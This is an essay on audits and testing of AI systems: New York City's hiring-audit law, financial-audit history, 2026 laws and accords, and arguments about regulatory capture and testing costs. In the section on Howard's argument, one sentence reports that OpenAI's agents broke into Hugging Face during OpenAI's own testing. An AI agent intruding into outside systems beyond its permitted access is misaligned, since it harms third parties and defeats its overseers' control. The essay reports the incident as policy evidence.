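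AI Now objected to open-ended audits but not to those that regulators carry out to enforce a particular law, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the algorithm behind the travel website Trivago. On this view, a government should first decide what is forbidden and then check for violations. Most 2023 plans for frontier AI, however, put testing first and left rules until the science had improved.

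### New York's hiring law

New York City provided an early test of compulsory audits. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If half of the male applicants advance and 40% of the female applicants do, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

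For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published a report.

These figures cannot show whether most employers broke the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. The 14 reports would mean that 70% complied if 20 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but only 7% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues called this problem "null compliance",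 because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry had told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market scored below that. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

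Employers had a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fines for publishing nothing came to at most $547,500 a year, and the city would first have to show that the law applied. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were selectively publishing good results, but their data fit that explanation.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits and included only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They judged the audits inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because so many applicants' sex or race was missing. For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Suppose 10 of another 50 applicants, who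 did not state their sex, also advance. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.73.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A repost of the Comptroller's announcement by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) said the city had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, the same difficulty Wright and colleagues had described. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's summary, reported that city officials had found one violation among 32 companies and the state's auditors found 17 possible ones. The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

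It is less clear whether the law gave false assurance. When it took effect, some news outlets wrongly told readers that employers would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". But the audit reports could hardly have reassured job applicants, since even trained students struggled to find them. The law seems to have failed mostly by having little effect.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of early audits reply that even a weak audit gives people something to improve. The history of financial auditing supports this argument. When English law first required audits in the mid-nineteenth century, auditors had no profession, training or common standards. American legislation after the 1929 stock market crash required public companies to produce audited accounts, and in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors. Goodman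 and Tréhu also drew on this history, but in an earlier version of their paper, *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (September 2022), they called it fanciful to expect AI audits to work like financial ones yet.

The improvements in financial auditing took more than a century, and the largest followed disasters. Investors lost fortunes to bad audits, but the economy recovered and lawmakers could learn from the failure. Waiting for a failure is a poor way to learn about a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

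The Netherlands Court of Audit showed that audits can be more demanding from the start. It published a framework for judging government algorithms and, in 2022, applied it to nine of them, of which only three passed. The auditors could obtain documents and interview officials because the state was examining itself, but Goodman and Tréhu warned that private companies might give less access.

The other main reply is that public tests have already changed products. Raji and colleagues credited outside investigations with lawsuits, voluntary moratoriums, and the recall or radical redesign of some systems. For these results, outsiders had to be able to reach the system, find a fault anyone could understand, and publish it, but they did not need a perfect audit regime. In the field scan, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems unless they face public pressure.

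Frontier models fit this pattern in part. Outsiders can test a released chatbot for prejudice or bad medical advice and embarrass its developer into fixing it. But a developer under public pressure cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

### Laws and promises in 2026

In 2026 Illinois made audits mandatory from 2028, and California decided to create a registry of auditors. Both measures address complaints that scholars had made years earlier.

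A registry helps determine who may audit. Raji and colleagues found that in every scheme they surveyed where the audited company picks and pays its auditor, the auditor needs some form of accreditation. Registration might have disqualified a careless auditor, or one with a financial interest in the result. It would not give a competent auditor a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Respondents to the field scan had also ranked accrediting auditors among the least urgent of 13 reforms, well behind requiring audits.

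Illinois makes audits compulsory, but New York City's experience suggests what could undermine that requirement. If a developer may decide whether a model or a danger is covered, its failure to publish an audit will be as hard to interpret as an employer's. A missing audit would be easier to notice in Illinois than in New York City, because only a handful of well-known companies build frontier models. Even so, an audit that only confirms that a company followed its own safety policy would let the company choose the standard.

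The federal government took a different approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump planned to appoint somebody to oversee it. The accord provides for an outside examiner and someone inside the company to receive the findings, in more detail than the voluntary commitments of 2023 did. But it is also voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody could use it to stop a company's board from releasing a model in which the auditor had found a serious danger.

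## Whether testing rules would favour the largest companies

Unlike the White House accord, a law could make testing compulsory for every developer of a frontier model. In 2023 some critics thought this would be worse than voluntary testing, because the companies best able to comply with such a law were the ones asking for it. They called this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

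The economist George Stigler formalised the idea of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts his view that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence helped to produce it. By this definition, a rule that suits a large company is not capture if the company had no part in it, or if the company lobbied for it but it serves the public. Capture does include cases where lobbying leaves a rule too weak to protect anyone.

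Critics made three claims, which need different evidence. The first was that large developers wanted testing rules to keep rivals out. The second was that the rules would keep rivals out whatever the developers wanted. The third was that these developers would write the tests that governments adopted.

### What the companies asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies should have to test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. He also suggested licensing or registration for models above a certain level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). By the end of the month the business press was suspicious, in articles such as The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with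 red tape* (2023).

Anthropic went into more detail that June in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* to a US government agency. The comment proposed that the law require that outside experts attack a model before its release. It also proposed that developers confidentially register any training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more with their government before starting. Few if any companies had trained a model that large, so the registration requirement would have applied first to Anthropic and its closest competitors. Other positions in the comment would have protected the company, such as its objection to laws that hold developers solely liable for all harm.

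### Whether they wanted to keep rivals out

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, accused large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported this along with the angry replies. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the people attempting to capture the regulation of AI, according to Futurism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

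1. These companies sell access to models that they keep on their own servers.
2. Free open models threaten that business.
3. Fear of catastrophe makes governments more likely to restrict open models.
4. The companies' leaders warned of catastrophe and asked for rules.
5. Therefore they did so to protect their business.

AI companies' warnings of catastrophe and requests for rules don't show that they were seeking a competitive advantage, because people who sincerely expected a catastrophe would have done the same. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for OpenAI's secrecy about its models. His statement is good evidence that competition influenced what the company published, but weak evidence about why it wanted a law.

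The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His departure is some evidence that he was sincere, but it is little evidence that Google was. LeCun had in any case accused Hinton only of helping the companies "inadvertently".

Those who accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture also had commercial interests. Meta relied on open models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Marc Andreessen, who warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", invests in start-ups. Wei, Ezell and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests. If a commercial interest discredits Altman's warning, it also discredits LeCun's, but neither man's motives determine whether a particular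 rule is good.

### Howard's argument from the rules themselves

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had already made a case that did not depend on anyone's motives. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and pointed out that many of its authors had links to OpenAI and Google. His argument runs roughly as follows:

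1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm, and a general-purpose model is such a tool.
2. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can do far more than people with the service, and can use it to build better models faster.
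4. If newcomers need a licence to build a model as good as the best, they will find it even harder to catch up.
5. Therefore power will collect in a few companies and in the board that grants the licences, and everyone else will try to steal, bribe or buy their way in.

Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use models rather than how developers make them. For example, anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first.

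The argument is strong against a rule that demands a guarantee of safety, but a testing rule need not demand one. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a well-funded attacker in 2025 and then published its weights. The argument's second step does apply to a model so dangerous that testing its refusals would reassure no one, since users can remove them. A rule would then keep the model from the public, and the rule's supporters would say that was its purpose.

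Howard also thought that restrictions would not work, because people can easily copy weights and volunteers could train models together on gaming computers. If that were entirely true, the large companies could hardly keep their advantage. He could reply that restrictions would take access from law-abiding users but not from thieves. His claim that a model cannot do harm until somebody uses it has been harder to apply since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. A law that covered only customers' use would not have applied to that incident.

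A milder version of the worry drew wide support that autumn. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. Its signatories included Ng and LeCun, as well as a partner at Andreessen's firm and founders of Mistral, a French developer of open models. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who had studied weak audits of AI systems, also signed, so the worry extended beyond people with money at stake. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks and disagreed about how developers should release them.

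### A $2 million testing bill

Cost alone would be enough for Howard's fourth step to hold, even if no board ever refused a licence. If testing a model properly costs $2 million, that is 20% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. The cost is about the same for both because most of the work doesn't depend on the developer's size. Anthropic reported that BBQ, the test of stereotypes that some of its models had passed without answering, took eight researchers six months to build, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Delay also hurts small companies more, since a start-up with six months of cash can't easily wait six weeks for a result.

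Lawmakers can exempt small companies by setting a threshold. The table uses invented companies and two possible thresholds, $500 million in yearly revenue and $100 million in training cost. California's legislators later put both figures into bills.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Training cost | $2 million as a share of revenue | Revenue threshold | Training-cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
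| Small firm adapting an existing model | $10 million | $1 million | 20% | Exempt | Exempt |
| Start-up with rich investors | $10 million | $150 million | 20% | Exempt | Must test |
| Firm just over the revenue threshold | $510 million | $50 million | 0.4% | Must test | Exempt |
| Very large developer | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.02% | Must test | Must test |

A threshold based on either revenue or training cost would exempt the small firm, which answers the simplest form of the complaint. The start-up is a harder case, because a revenue threshold would exempt it even though its model might be among the most dangerous in the world, while a training-cost threshold would make it spend a fifth of its revenue on testing. But that is only 1.3% of what it spent on training, so the cost of training already keeps out far more competitors than the cost of testing would.

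The burden on companies just above a revenue threshold depends on where lawmakers set it. A $2 million testing bill would be about 0.4% of revenue for a company with $510 million in revenue, but almost 20% for one that had barely crossed a $10 million threshold. Lawmakers could instead charge every company 0.02% of revenue. The smaller company would then pay $2,000, and a public fund or the larger companies would have to cover the remaining $1,998,000. Even free testing would take up engineers' time, as Anthropic found when it worked with ARC.

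A threshold based on computation is easy to check but is a weak indicator of danger. Anthropic called 10<sup>26</sup> operations a stopgap and wanted rules to depend on what a model can do. Finding that out requires testing, so a rule based on abilities brings back the cost that the threshold was meant to avoid.

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed a compromise in which every covered system would take a fast automated test and only those that raised an alarm would take a thorough one. If the fast test cost $50,000 and one model in ten needed a thorough test costing $2 million, the average cost per model would be $250,000. But Anthropic wanted the fast test to err on the side of raising alarms, and if half the models raised one, the average would rise to about $1 million. The company acknowledged that a testing regime that is accurate but hard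 to run would favour companies with greater resources.

Thresholds protect developers of open models less. A volunteer group may fall below every threshold, but it may also build on a large company's open model, and lawmakers then have to decide whether the original developer is responsible for what others do to that model. If so, few companies will risk publishing weights. If a rule requires testing as thorough as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a non-profit developer could hardly afford it. Testing open models more thoroughly makes sense for safety because nobody can recall them, but such a rule would still burden open developers, even if no company had lobbied for it.

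### What companies did when bills appeared

California's SB 1047, introduced in early 2024, would have made developers test for catastrophic dangers before release. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Mozilla (2024), which had commented on the bill with the open-source AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, warned of serious harm to open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it applied only to the largest models, though he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

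Large developers' opposition to the bill counts against the idea that they welcomed any testing rule as a barrier to rivals. It doesn't fully refute the accusation, because a company seeking protection from small competitors has little reason to support a law that exempts them. The opposition also shows that a company can be both large and open, since Meta was one of the largest companies the bill would have covered and the best-known publisher of open models.

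In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have the revenue and almost certainly train at that scale. The law mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require outside testing.

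Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when he told the Senate that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 he, Hassabis and Amodei had each published a plan for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opened, and Altman wanted an American-led international body that would certify companies and countries. Altman had asked for licences, warned against regulation and then asked for certification, which is not obviously what a settled scheme to shut out rivals would produce. Axios still expected start-ups and open-source developers to face "a much steeper climb" than companies that already employ lawyers and security staff.

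Research on industry influence mostly suggests that it leads to weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society, whose main worry was that regulatory capture would lead to little or no regulation of AI, or to rules that give some goals too much priority over others. The researchers did not interview companies, and they recorded the experts' concerns without measuring industry's influence.

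Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Among the most common arguments they found was that regulation stifles innovation. They also pointed to a political fund, backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, that had pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and reporters write more about controversial lobbying. Abeba Birhane had signed the Mozilla-led letter in 2023. Her two positions are consistent, because a company can gain both from a rule that burdens its rivals and from having no rule at all.

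### Who would write the tests

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) listed regulators' dependence on information from industry among the known routes to regulatory capture. Anthropic's 2023 comment shows how that dependence can arise in testing without bad faith. Anthropic recommended that, for the time being, auditors define the goals of an evaluation while companies test their own systems, because AI companies had most of the skill in drawing out a model's abilities. It also recognised the conflict of interest in this arrangement and wanted government funding for independent tests.

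Defenders of responsible scaling policies, such as Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, hoped that governments would base binding rules on these policies. Critics feared this because it would also put the companies' choice of dangers and thresholds into law.

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations followed a similar path. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at the companies, mentioned it in July 2023, a month after Anthropic's comment. President Biden's executive order on AI used it that October to decide which developers had to report to the government, and California's legislators used it later. Critics quoted in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* called it an arbitrary limit on development, although the order required reports and did not forbid larger models. Anyone could have chosen a round number, and this one may have been sensible, but it also left out the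 companies' existing products.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies dominate the evidence in public comments, using 2,664 comments on 40 US government requests concerning AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

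Citations are only a rough measure of influence, and the study could not cover private meetings. It also leaves out the companies' main advantage in testing, which is having the models and the engineers who know how to use them. A government that hires its own testers, as Britain has done, can reduce that advantage.

Hassabis's July 2026 plan relies less on the state. He proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling a model. Anthropic had warned in 2024 that industry-led consortia may favour approaches with high compliance costs for companies of every size. Under Hassabis's plan, a start-up might have to meet standards that its largest competitors paid to develop.
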